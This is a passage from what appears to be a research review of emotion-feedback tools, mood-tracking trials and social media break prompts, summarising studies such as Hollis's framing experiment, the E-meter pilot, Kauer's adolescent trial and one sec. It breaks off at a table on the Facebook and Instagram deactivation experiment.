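One participant's reply to Eva argued that abortion was necessary in some cases of rape. The dashboard gave the draft a high score for fear. When the participant deleted the word "rape", the score went down. "I'm not actively afraid," the participant explained.

The program looked for words associated with emotions and sorted them into its five categories, so it could not distinguish a frightened writer from someone discussing a frightening subject. Users could lower their score by removing an emotional word, even when their argument depended on it. A user who did this regularly would learn to write vaguely about serious subjects without feeling any calmer. The researchers used the same program to measure emotion in the final replies, so some of the extra sadness they found may reflect what people chose to discuss.

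Participants were more sceptical about the analysis of their own drafts than of Eva's comment. Seven of the 36 who saw their own emotions called the system inaccurate, and four described a mismatch with what they felt. One said that their anger had been stronger than the sadness displayed. Only two people called the analysis of Eva wrong. Three called it accurate, one because it confirmed a suspicion that she was scared and angry. They could not ask Eva what she felt, and a reading can seem most convincing when the user has no way to check it.

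Some of those who saw their own emotions also felt censored, but nobody made that complaint about the analysis of Eva. One called the tool "hectoring and judgmental" and said they knew their own feelings better than an algorithm did. Another seems to have partly accepted the tool's reading. They had not thought of their draft as negative until the dashboard scored it that way, and then they found it hard to tone down.

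Fourteen participants across the two groups asked for a clearer explanation of the scores. One suggested highlighting the words that raised them. Highlighting would have shown the writer of the reply about rape what had gone wrong, so they would not have needed to experiment with deletions.

### Telling people what their comments led to

Verma, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Emotion Regulation in Social Media Conversations through Self-Reflection*, propose feedback that would show a writer how a comment had affected the conversation that followed, rather than describe the writer's emotions. They collected 75 Twitter conversations that began with posts by Australian politicians. A classifier labelled every reply with one of six emotions, and a second program estimated each reply's influence from its emotion, its distance from the original post and the number of responses it drew.

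The researchers then looked for replies that were both influential and highly toxic. A platform could colour these replies by emotion and show users how much they had contributed to the anger in the thread. It could also freeze a reply so nobody could respond to it. Verma and colleagues argue that facts about what has already happened will prompt more reflection than a warning about what might happen.

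They calculate that acting on the selected replies could cut toxicity by up to 12%, compared with 7% for a system that considered only the toxicity of the text. But they used old conversations, and no user saw the feedback. The calculation depends on what happens when a platform restricts certain replies, so it doesn't show whether people would write more kindly if they learned about their influence. Some might enjoy learning how much anger they had caused.

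### What thirteen students learned from EmoTrack

EmoTrack, an app described in Zhang's 2024 dissertation (posted online in 2026), gives people feedback on what they watch instead of what they write. Thirteen students used the app for a week and recorded whether they felt "good", "okay" or "not good" before and after watching YouTube. Eight of them then gave interviews.

The students reported feeling better after 61% of recorded sessions, the same after 31% and worse after 8%. Without a comparison, these figures cannot show that YouTube improved anyone's mood, since people may also feel better after an hour away from their coursework. The records also had gaps, as half of the interviewees said they tended to forget to log their mood, and some had watched two or three videos before remembering.

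Even so, several students learned something from the report. One had forgotten how low she had felt all week until she saw the record. Another realised how many videos she had watched only because YouTube had recommended or automatically played them. She deleted the app from her phone and decided to watch only on a laptop. Zhang counted this as the deepest level of reflection in the study and thought only this student had reached it. The others mostly noticed patterns or said they would cut down.

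Some students doubted that the videos had caused the changes in mood. Two pointed out that the final rating might reflect only the last video or the most memorable one. Zhang found a similar problem when testing the app, because food videos appeared under "feel better", "feel worse" and "no change".

The study is useful evidence that people can reflect on such a record, but it did not test whether reflecting made them feel better. Zhang both designed the app and conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged polite answers. The students entered their own moods, so they did not have to decide whether to believe a computer's estimate. Trials of mood diaries, covered in the next section, can provide more evidence about wellbeing.

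### Can a reading change the feeling it reports?

Suppose Leila feels slightly tense before a video call, and her watch displays "stressed". She may start looking for something to worry about. If it had displayed "alert", she might have taken the same feeling as a sign that she was ready.

Victoria Hollis and colleagues tested this possibility in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), using skin conductance, a measure of sweating. Dritsa and Houben point out in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) that companies interpret this measure differently, with some calling it stress and others excitement. Hollis and colleagues showed 64 people skin-conductance data with one of three descriptions. The positive description presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", the negative one presented it as a sign of being "stressed", and the control description gave no interpretation.

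People's judgements of their own emotions shifted towards the description they saw. Negative descriptions increased stress and positive ones reduced it, according to Dritsa and Houben's summary. Participants described strategies for testing the system, but they deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had access to emotions they could not perceive. In a separate survey of 188 people, the researchers found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking, and many respondents expected it to measure their experiences objectively.

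The shift may mean that the description changed how people felt, or only that it changed the word they chose for the same sensation. Self-reports cannot easily distinguish between the two. The difference matters to psychologists, but either effect could change what Leila does next. If she believes she is stressed, she might cancel the call.

Either effect also makes a tool look more accurate than it is. A developer might show users the label "stressed", ask whether they feel stressed and count each "yes" as a success. Some of those users would have said no if they hadn't seen the label. To avoid this, the developer has to collect the user's own report before showing an estimate. A similar bias could arise when a tool labels posts instead of people. One Tweet Moodifier user said that before they read a tweet, the coloured borders gave "a reason to hope" that it would be positive.

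### A mood meter that moved at random

People can believe a reading of their emotions even when it doesn't come from a real measurement. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed. The web page said that an algorithm assessed how positive or negative their writing was, but the gauge moved randomly in response to each longer word, with a small built-in bias that made it drift slowly in one direction.

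The median accuracy rating was 5 on a seven-point scale, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as inaccurate. Several had tested it by adding positive words or watching how it reacted to words such as "father" and "trust". The meter could easily pass this kind of test by luck, because a needle that can only go up or down will often move in the expected direction. When it did not, some people made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with."

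Three participants seemed to think that the meter could detect real feelings that their words did not express. One gave their writing a mood score of 3, while the meter showed 1. The participant agreed that the writing alone deserved a nearly neutral score, but added that the week had been emotionally challenging. The participant thus treated a wrong score for the text as an insight into how they felt, and this kind of reasoning can make almost any reading seem correct.

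Springer and colleagues describe the study as a small pilot. Four participants were the researchers' contacts, who tried early versions so the team could fix problems, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody used a working meter for comparison. The study also did not measure whether the needle changed anyone's mood, so it is evidence about trust, not emotional effects. People would presumably trust a tool with real but modest accuracy even more readily.

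### Calming people with a slower pulse

False feedback can also be soothing. EmotionCheck is a wristband that Jean Costa and colleagues developed at Cornell University. When the wearer's heart rate rises, it taps their wrist slightly more slowly than their heart is beating. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), Costa explained that wearers who are not thinking about the taps have the impression that they are "actually feeling" their own pulse. In an experiment with 67 people, the device reduced anxiety without distracting them.

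*The calming effect of a new wearable device* (Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar effect with a different wristband, called doppel. Everyone in the experiment wore it while waiting to give a speech and believed that it was measuring their blood pressure. It vibrated slowly, like a heartbeat, for one group and stayed off for the other. The people who felt the vibration reported less anxiety, and their skin conductance rose less. The difference in skin conductance makes it less likely that the vibration changed only how people described their feelings.

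But this experiment did not give anyone a false reading of their own heart rate. The participants had a different explanation for the device, and a slow rhythm may be calming whatever people think it represents. The findings therefore support the idea that signals on the body can influence feelings, but they do not show that believing a false reading causes the effect.

If the words "alert and engaged" make people less stressed, a kind designer might prefer them whether or not they are accurate. *On Being Told How We Feel* suggests that future systems could use such framing effects deliberately, and that users could take a more active part in interpreting their own emotions. These proposals can conflict, because a person who relies on a reading to understand a feeling has reason to object if the designer chose it to change the feeling. The conflict is worse when the designer wants something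 other than the user's comfort, as a later section discusses.

### Who has the last word on a feeling?

Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Emotional Biosensing* that emotion-sensing products raise the question of whose account of a person's feelings counts as authoritative knowledge. They quote marketing for the Microsoft Band, a fitness wristband: "This device can know me better than I know myself."

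The worry holds even though people are sometimes wrong about their feelings. A friend may notice that Leila is upset before she does, but if she says she is only tired, the friend can ask more questions or take her word for it. A score from a sensor looks like a measurement, and she has no other measurement to check it against, so she may accept it even when she was right. If this becomes a habit, she may also get less practice at noticing and naming her own feelings.

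Springer and colleagues describe an earlier program, KnowMe, that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its description of them but hesitated to do so, even when they disagreed with it or found it unflattering. One user said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

Howell and colleagues also object to the power designers gain by choosing the categories. One product reduces mood to a number from 0 to 100. Others sort it into a few labels and suggest exercises to move the user towards the preferred ones, which assumes everyone should want to feel that way. A suggested breathing exercise may be welcome on a busy morning but insulting during a family emergency. Treating stress as something for the individual to manage can also draw attention away from causes such as poverty and discrimination. A social media tool could make the same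 mistake by advising someone who has just received a stream of abusive messages to calm down.

Howell and colleagues accept that these products help some people. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot randomised trial, provides some experimental support for this. It tested the Anxiety Meter, which gave autistic children feedback on bodily signs of anxiety that many of them find difficult to notice. Under stressful conditions in a laboratory, children who used the device were more likely to begin calming strategies such as deep breathing, and their heart rates rose less than the control group's. They also reported feeling calmer. Their breathing did not differ significantly from the control group's, and a laboratory pilot cannot show lasting benefits, but the device seems to have helped these children gain some control over their feelings.

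The Anxiety Meter was meant to make children aware of their anxiety in time to act on it, which is a different aim from determining what someone feels about a post. An alert can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the user can check it and the suggested response does little harm.

Not everyone defers to a machine, either. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people with strong bodily awareness trusted their own sensations over the device and used it mainly to confirm what they already thought. The participant who called the emotion dashboard hectoring readily rejected it. People who are least sure what they feel are probably the most likely to defer, and they also stand to gain the most from a good reading.

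### Readings that users can question

Defenders of emotion feedback can accept much of the argument about authority and respond with better design. Howell and colleagues call for humility in claims about emotion, but do not ask designers to abandon sensing. A humble version of Leila's dashboard might say "You frowned several times while reading this. What was going on?" instead of "You were angry at 9:14." She could answer that she was concentrating on a recipe, and the tool would save her answer rather than a guess that she was angry.

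This reading draws her attention to the frown, which she may have missed, and lets her decide what it means. It also avoids presenting a weak inference as a measurement. If she records how she feels before she sees the tool's estimate, the estimate cannot influence her answer. If the two differ, she can reconsider how she feels or decide that the software made a mistake.

KnowMe's users showed that a button for corrections is not enough. People may use one more readily when the label describes someone else's writing. About 35% of Tweet Moodifier's users changed at least one label, and together they corrected 3% of the tweets they saw. Users have more reason to correct a tool that learns from them, but each correction changed the label only for the person who made it. Saldías and Picard did not retrain the classifier, so it would have gone on making the same errors.

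Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, explained to users how a working emotion detector reached its results. Some then thought the detector was more accurate, and others thought it was less accurate. A user who learns that a "fear" score comes from counting words has good reason to trust it less. Trust should match the tool's real accuracy, and an explanation that merely sounds technical could raise it too high.

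Designers can also avoid labels. Howell and colleagues describe fabric that slowly changes colour in response to the wearer's data, and chocolate shaped into bar graphs of recorded laughter. These displays encourage people to talk about an experience without scoring it. Dritsa and Houben cite research in which people who discussed their data with others came to see apparent mismatches differently.

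None of the experiments described here compared a tentative reading with a confident one, so the case for tentative readings is mostly inferred from the harm that confident ones can do. *On Being Told How We Feel* came closest, with a version that gave no interpretation and left participants to decide what the data meant. This suits people who can already name what they feel, but those who can't may learn little from an unlabelled curve and may be the most likely to accept whatever label a tool offers.

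## Does tracking one's own mood improve wellbeing?

Recording one's mood probably does little for wellbeing by itself. In trials that compared mood tracking with no tracking, both groups usually improved by similar amounts. In many other trials, participants got so much extra help that the effect of tracking can't be isolated. Tracking seems to help people recognise their feelings more than it improves their wellbeing, and a minority find it stressful.

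Mood diaries are a simpler way than automated emotion recognition to test whether paying attention to feelings helps, and researchers have studied them in far more people.

### Why tracking might help

Putting a feeling into words, which psychologists call affect labelling, may weaken it. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them photographs of emotional faces. The amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, was less active when people chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name to match the person's gender. These people were labelling someone else's emotion, though. In *Feelings Into Words* (2012), Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske had people who were afraid of spiders approach a live tarantula. A week later, those who had described their own fear aloud sweated less near a spider than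 those who had used other techniques, but they did not report feeling less afraid.

In many apps, users only rate their mood from 1 to 5, without naming an emotion. The labelling experiments give more support to apps in which users describe their mood with a word.

Tracking may also teach people to distinguish more finely between their emotions. Someone who knows that she feels lonely, rather than just "bad", has a better idea of what to do about it. Widdershoven, Wichers and colleagues found that depressed patients made finer distinctions of this kind after a period of tracking (*Effect of self-monitoring through experience sampling on emotion differentiation in depression*).

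A record can also reveal triggers. *A collaborative realist review of remote measurement technologies for depression*, which covers research on young people, explains that people can become more self-aware as they see how events and thoughts lead to later emotions, and may then find better ways of coping. The review found consistent gains in self-awareness but inconclusive evidence on depression. In interviews summarised in *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*, 16 of 21 patients said tracking had helped them understand their illness, and about half thought identifying their feelings had improved their mood.

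### Why it might backfire

A person who has to report a low mood several times a day may start dwelling on it. This repetitive, unproductive thinking, called rumination, often accompanies depression. Danish researchers became concerned about rumination after the first trial of MONARCA, a smartphone tracking system for people with bipolar disorder, which involves periods of both depression and mania. According to *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*, the trial found no overall effect. Secondary analyses suggested that the system reduced manic symptoms but might prolong depressive ones.

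People may also worry about their scores, especially if they treat happiness as a target. In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Those who tried to make themselves happy, or kept rating their happiness as they listened, ended up less happy than those who did neither. Mauss, Tamir and colleagues found a similar effect in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011). Women who had just read an article praising happiness enjoyed a cheerful film less than women who had read a different article, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt.

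These were short laboratory experiments, and a diary does not have to set a mood target. An app that celebrates a week of good moods gives users a reason to be disappointed by a sad entry, but one that rewards them for completing an entry does not.

### What happened when young people tracked their moods

Kauer, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Self-monitoring Using Mobile Phones in the Early Stages of Adolescent Depression*, came close to isolating the effect of mood questions. They recruited 118 people aged 14 to 24 through Australian family doctors, who judged that each had at least mild mental health problems. Participants borrowed phones that prompted them four times a day for two to four weeks. Both groups recorded everyday matters such as activities, sleep and diet, but only the non-comparison group also recorded mood, stress, and alcohol and cannabis use. Both groups then discussed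 their records with their doctors.

The table compares average scores at the start and at a follow-up six weeks after that discussion.

| Measure | Tracked mood and stress | Tracked everyday matters only |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional self-awareness (0–132) | 61.6 → 68.9 | 61.1 → 62.2 |
| Depression (0–42) | 20.4 → 13.5 | 19.4 → 12.5 |
| Rumination (0–20) | 14.0 → 11.7 | 12.8 → 11.2 |

Self-awareness rose more in the group that tracked mood, but depression scores fell by 6.9 points in both groups. Rumination also fell in both, with no significant difference between them, so the trial provides no evidence that mood questions made these young people dwell on their problems. The analysis included 114 people, 67% of whom completed every questionnaire.

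Kauer and colleagues still conclude that tracking reduced depression by increasing self-awareness. Their statistical model divides the effect of tracking into an indirect part, which works through self-awareness, and a direct part, which is everything else. They estimated that the indirect part lowered depression by about 0.6 points a week compared with the other group. The direct part raised it by about the same amount, although that estimate was not statistically significant. The two parts nearly cancel out, as the equal falls in the table would suggest.

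The indirect estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −5.6 to −0.003, barely excluding zero. Participants who became more self-aware also tended to become less depressed, but because the researchers could randomize only mood tracking, they couldn't establish which change caused the other. Recovering from depression may have made it easier for participants to reflect on their feelings.

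The gain in self-awareness is better supported, but it was measured by people's own answers to a questionnaire that the researchers assembled from older ones, so it shows how well people thought they understood their emotions.

### Adding tracking to treatment for depression

A Dutch trial compared tracking with no tracking among 161 outpatients starting treatment for depression. Of these, 110 answered questions on their phones five times a day for 28 days. They received a report with graphs each week and discussed the last one with a research assistant. The other patients had only their usual treatment.

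Depression scores fell by an average of 11 points over the study, but no faster among the people who tracked. Tracking also didn't improve their relationships, their functioning at work or their sense of control over their lives. Nearly everyone received psychotherapy at some point, which may have left little for tracking to add. Most patients still liked the programme, and 86% of those who completed it would recommend it.

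Patients who answered at least three quarters of the prompts recovered better than those who answered fewer, but patients who did no tracking came in between. This is probably because people who were recovering well were more likely to keep answering, not because tracking helped them. The same may be true when a company finds that its most regular users are the happiest.

An earlier Dutch trial had more promising results. Hartmann, Wichers and colleagues (2015), in *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect*, report on 102 depressed outpatients, 81 of whom finished the trial. Some tracked their moods and got feedback, some tracked them without feedback, and some received only usual care. Depressive symptoms fell among those who tracked, and the improvement lasted in the group that got feedback. But that group also met someone face to face every week for six weeks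 to discuss their results, and these meetings may have helped more than the tracking.

### What advice adds to tracking

Two large trials tested whether an app works better when it adds advice to a mood diary. Watkins, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional competence self-help app versus cognitive behavioural self-help app*, recruited 1,262 people aged 16 to 22 in the UK, Germany, Spain and Belgium. None had a history of major depression, but all had traits that raised their risk, such as a tendency to worry or ruminate. Everyone got an app with daily mood ratings, a diary and graphs. One group got only these features. A second group also got exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to challenge negative thoughts and solve problems. A third also got training in understanding and managing emotions.

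After three months, the CBT app group scored 1.18 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 2.01) than the tracking-only group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 27. Of the CBT group, 31% scored above the cutoff for probable major depression, compared with 43% of the tracking-only group. The emotion training had no clear benefit over tracking alone. The CBT app's advantage had disappeared by 12 months.

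The average difference was less than half of 2.59 points, the smallest effect the researchers had considered worthwhile when planning the trial. They argue that a small benefit could still be valuable across a large population because the app is cheap. But 55% of participants did not complete the three-month questionnaire, and those who did may not have been typical.

Depression scores in the tracking-only group rose from 7.6 to 8.8 over the three months. This does not show that tracking made anyone worse, because the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and had no group without tracking. The trial can show only the effect of adding advice to a diary.

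The companion trial is probably a better guide to the average app user. In *Emotional competence self-help mobile phone app versus cognitive behavioural self-help app* (2024), the same team gave one of the three apps to each of 2,532 young people without the raised risk. Wellbeing after three months did not differ between the groups, and the largest gap was about half a point on a scale from 14 to 70. However, 48% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Adding advice to the diary brought these young people no measurable benefit, but every group again had a diary, so the trial could not show whether the diary itself helped.

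Some more enthusiastic findings are also weakened by the lack of a comparison group that didn't track mood. In *Brief App-Based Mood Monitoring and Mindfulness Intervention for First-Year College Students*, Hilt, Vachhani and colleagues (2025) gave students a mood-tracking app with or without short mindfulness exercises. Depression, anxiety, rumination and urges to self-injure fell in both groups, and the improvements lasted for the 12 weeks of follow-up. The researchers suggest that tracking is effective with or without mindfulness. But first-year students may feel better as they settle in, and people who join a study when they feel unusually bad often improve anyway.

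*A Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Workplace Mental Health* found that the Neurum app reduced distress among working adults in Hong Kong after four weeks. The app combined tracking with help delivered in the moment, so this result is not evidence that tracking alone works.

Researchers disagree about whether tracking is a treatment, and some use it as the comparison condition in trials of other treatments. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* describes a comparison group that rated mood and rumination three times a day, while another group answered the same questions and also received meditation exercises. *Minimally Guided App-Based Intervention for Nontreatment-Seeking Psychologically Distressed Adults*, a plan for another trial, uses mood logging as its comparison partly because logging gets people to reflect without giving them therapy.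 If logging helps, trials like these underestimate the total benefit of the apps they test.

### Trials in depression and bipolar disorder

The most rigorous summary of longer trials is a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions in Depression* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials in which people rated their symptoms at least weekly for three months or more. Eight trials met these criteria, five on bipolar disorder and three on depression, with 1,230 participants in total.

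The next table shows the average difference between the tracking and comparison groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. A negative number means the tracking group did better. Researchers usually call a difference of about 0.2 small.

| Condition and symptoms | Follow-up | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder, mania | 6–12 months | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
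| Bipolar disorder, depression | 6–12 months | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression | 6 months | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression | 12 months | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

The results for bipolar disorder are compatible with anything from a modest benefit to no effect for mania, and anything from a modest benefit to slight harm for depression. The 12-month result for people with depression is borderline statistically significant and comes from only two trials. Astill Wright and colleagues rated both trials at high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes, because the people assessing symptoms may have known who had received the programme.

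Even these small effects may not come from tracking. In one of the two depression trials, a website offered 103 people tracking along with CBT exercises, a discussion group and messages from a care manager. Over two years, about one extra person stayed in recovery for every eight who received the programme. The other trial used automated phone calls to ask 204 people about their symptoms and medication and give feedback on their answers. After six months, their depression scores were 2.5 points better than the comparison group's. This is closer to plain tracking, but the calls also included reminders about antidepressants.

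The trials in bipolar disorder also combined mood tracking with other support. In the three Danish trials, a nurse looked at the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse. The other two added coaching or educational material. One of these tested a phone programme called Livewell, which reduced relapses only among people already at low risk. Participants completed 78% of their daily check-ins in the first week and 47% in week 16.

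Some trials lost few people, but one Danish trial lost 22% of its tracking group and 53% of its comparison group, which makes the groups hard to compare. According to *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications*, researchers are now testing MONARCA with and without feedback to clinicians, which should help separate the effect of tracking from that of the nurse's calls. In an earlier trial described in *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients*, 82 people with bipolar disorder received either a paper mood diary or a phone program that suggested coping strategies based on their ratings. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups by the end.

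Astill Wright and colleagues take the results as an initial sign that frequent tracking does not greatly help or harm people. That is reasonable for the average patient, but only one of the eight trials reported adverse effects. In that trial, three participants found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful. The other trials may have had similar cases and not recorded them.

### Do repeated questions change the answers?

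Psychologists often study everyday life by sending people short questionnaires throughout the day. If the questions changed people's moods, the results would be misleading, so researchers have tested for this effect, which they call measurement reactivity.

In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) asked 313 German students about their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. Average mood neither rose nor fell steadily. The students became more certain of their answers and found them easier to give, but those asked nine times a day gained no more than those asked three times. They may have come to understand their feelings better or just got used to the rating scale. For someone choosing an app, the result suggests that a few entries a day are enough.

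Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues reviewed also found no effect on positive or negative feelings, but in one experiment, positive feelings declined among 151 students who answered long or short questionnaires several times a day for two weeks. Their ratings of emotional awareness also declined, although students said in interviews that they had become more aware of their emotions. People's impressions of how tracking affected them can therefore differ from their daily answers.

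An experiment by Conner and Reid, which varied how often people reported their happiness, suggests that averages may hide opposite effects in different groups. Happiness rose with frequent reporting among people with few signs of depression, but with infrequent reporting among those with more signs.

### Who is likely to benefit, and who may be harmed?

Conner and Reid's result fits the idea that paying attention to feelings helps people who can improve a bad mood. Ottenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who paid more attention to their feelings tended to be happier if they were good at improving a bad mood, and less happy if they were not. But when they tested this themselves, students who were poor at managing their moods did not get worse over the week. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is inconsistent.

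For people with depression, the content of the questions may matter. The Dutch trial of 161 patients used two versions of its diary, one mainly about pleasant activities and the other about worries, negative events and patterns of thought. Four of the 55 people given the second version dropped out because the questions made them feel worse. Nobody given the first version left for that reason. The numbers are small, but a depressed person who wants to keep a diary might do better to record what they enjoyed.

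People with bipolar disorder may benefit more from spotting early signs of an episode, such as sleeping less, particularly if they have agreed with a clinician on what to do next. In two of the Danish trials, depressive symptoms were slightly worse with tracking than without it, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even so, a patient whose diary seems to be worsening a low mood has good reason to stop keeping it.

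Mood tracking requires more caution with people at risk of suicide. In one study that Ottenstein and colleagues cite, happy mood declined during tracking among people who had attempted suicide, but not among healthy people or those with mood disorders who had made no attempt. Another found that suicidality increased among teenagers during repeated questioning. These findings don't prove that the questions were the cause, but they are reasons to involve a clinician rather than rely on an app.

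### From mood diaries to social media

None of these trials linked people's moods to particular posts or videos. EmoTrack did, but with only 13 students and no comparison group. The trials of general mood apps therefore give some idea of what to expect from a social media diary, but they do not test its main attraction, which is showing users which content makes them feel worse.

Most social media users are not patients, so the trial of healthy young people is the most relevant, and it gives little reason to expect mood tracking to improve their wellbeing in general. Greater self-awareness may be more useful to these users than it was to patients, because noticing depression does not cure it, while a user who notices that a certain account always leaves her irritable can unfollow it.

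Leila could also blame the wrong account for her low mood. Suppose she rates her mood at bedtime for two weeks and notes whether she read political posts that evening. She feels low on six of the eight evenings with politics and on two of the six without. Even if political posts had no connection with her mood, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 16% of the time, making politics look like the trigger. If she also compares her mood with whether she saw sport, celebrity news or her cousin's holiday pictures, one of them may well look harmful by chance.

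Mood can also influence what people choose to read. Leila may turn to political arguments after a bad day at work, so her diary would show political posts alongside low moods that the posts did not cause. Rating her mood before and after scrolling would help, although a bad day might also make her mood more likely to fall further during the evening. A better method is to toss a coin each evening to decide whether she will avoid politics. Over several weeks, bad days at work should then be about equally common on both kinds of evening. She will still know which kind it is, so her expectations may affect her ratings, but the comparison will be fairer than one based on her ordinary diary.

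Researchers could test the diary by adapting Kauer and colleagues' design. One group would record what they viewed, a second would record how they felt as well, and a third would record nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the mood questions help, and comparing the first and third would show whether keeping a record changes what people watch. The questions would need careful timing, because a prompt in the middle of scrolling also interrupts it, and any benefit might come from the interruption. The diary would also reveal more than an ordinary mood log, since it would show what each person was viewing when they felt low.

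## Do prompts to take a break or seek help work?

Break prompts can reduce how often people open an app and how long they stay in it, at least among people who install a tool for that purpose. There is little evidence that they improve mood. Even staying off Facebook or Instagram for five weeks made people feel only slightly better, so a reminder that users can dismiss would probably do less. Platforms base break prompts on time rather than emotion, and they show prompts to seek help when what people write or search for shows signs of crisis.

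### What triggers the prompts

Instagram bases its break prompts for teenagers on time spent in the app and time of day. Meta, which owns Instagram, automatically reminds users of its teen accounts to close the app after 60 minutes of use in a day. It also turns on a sleep mode from 10 PM to 7 AM, which mutes notifications and shows another reminder. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to change the 60-minute reminder, according to Meta.

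MediaPost's *Instagram's 'Nighttime Nudges' Feature Aims to Help Teens Curb App Use* describes another prompt, which appears when teenagers spend more than 10 minutes on short videos or direct messages late at night. They cannot turn it off, but they can ignore it and continue for as long as they like. Digital Trends' *Instagram’s Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time* reported that Instagram's first break reminder reached fewer people because users had to switch it on and set a timer.

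Other services use similar triggers. In March 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend with a passcode. Later that year, YouTube began showing under-18s a full-screen break reminder after every hour of viewing, unless they changed the setting. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT conversations in August 2025. Some laws now require such reminders, as a later section explains.

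None of these break prompts estimates how the user feels, so someone laughing at a friend's videos gets the same reminder as someone who has spent the hour reading abuse. Prompts to seek help are closer to emotion recognition, but they respond to signs of danger rather than an ordinary bad mood. ChatGPT may suggest a crisis line when a user writes about suicide, and Instagram and TikTok offer support to people who search for certain terms.

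### A pause before the app opens

The best-known independent tool is the app one sec. When a user taps on Instagram, for example, one sec opens first and shows a breathing exercise for a few seconds (Lucks, 2025, *Good for Both the Climate and Well-Being*). It then shows how many times the user has recently tried to open Instagram and asks whether they still want to continue.

The main study of one sec followed 280 users for six weeks. When the pause appeared, they gave up on opening the app 36% of the time, on average. By the end, they also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57%. The effect did not fade during the study, and the fall in attempts suggests that some users were losing the habit of reaching for the app.

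The study compared users' later behaviour with their first week and had no control group of similar people without the tool. People often install such a tool when they have just decided to cut down, so some might have cut down without it. The tool's developers also took part in the research. Afterwards, users said they spent less time on the apps and were more satisfied with how they used them, but someone can be satisfied with using Instagram less without being happier in general.

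A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the parts of the pause. The option to back out reduced viewing most, followed by the delay. A message asking people to think about their choice had no effect, which suggests that reminders that rely on their wording may not work well.

### Reminders during use

An app called Wellspent interrupts people who are already scrolling. Users choose which apps they want to use less, how long a session may last and what they would rather be doing. When a session runs over, a full-screen message shows the time spent, suggests the activity they chose and lets them quit or continue.

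Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, tested an app that sends reminders on 70 iPhone users. Half received the reminders for a week and could keep them for a second week. Compared with the other half, they cut their time on their most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 16 to 43). They also rated their phone use as less problematic, but their scores for compulsive social media use did not fall significantly.

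*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports how participants in the same trial felt. Average wellbeing rose from 3.30 to 3.80 on a six-point scale in the group with reminders and from 3.18 to 3.33 in the other group. The difference between groups was not statistically significant for wellbeing, positive feelings, negative feelings or stress. Stress fell more among people who started with more problematic phone use, but this was the only significant result among four such comparisons. Only about 50 people supplied final scores, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

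Wellspent's users had asked for help and set their own limits, but a platform's default reminder also reaches people who want to keep watching. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. They describe a test of the company's 60-minute prompt for teenagers, in which average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Effects may also fade as people get used to a prompt. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which smartwatch reminders reduced screen time at first, but the reduction shrank over two weeks. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used the iPhone's built-in features, people began to return to their old pattern of use after a few days.

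A review cited by Ahmed and colleagues found that locking people out of apps worked better than notifying them, but users often found the locks frustrating. Frustrated users can uninstall the tool, so results from those who keep it may overstate its effectiveness. Mertens and colleagues argue that letting people set their own limits reduces resistance, but few of the 334 self-control tools in a review they cite offered this flexibility.

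### What happens when people leave for weeks

An experiment on quitting gives a rough idea of how much a break prompt could improve mood. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

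| Result of staying off the platform | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of someone who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
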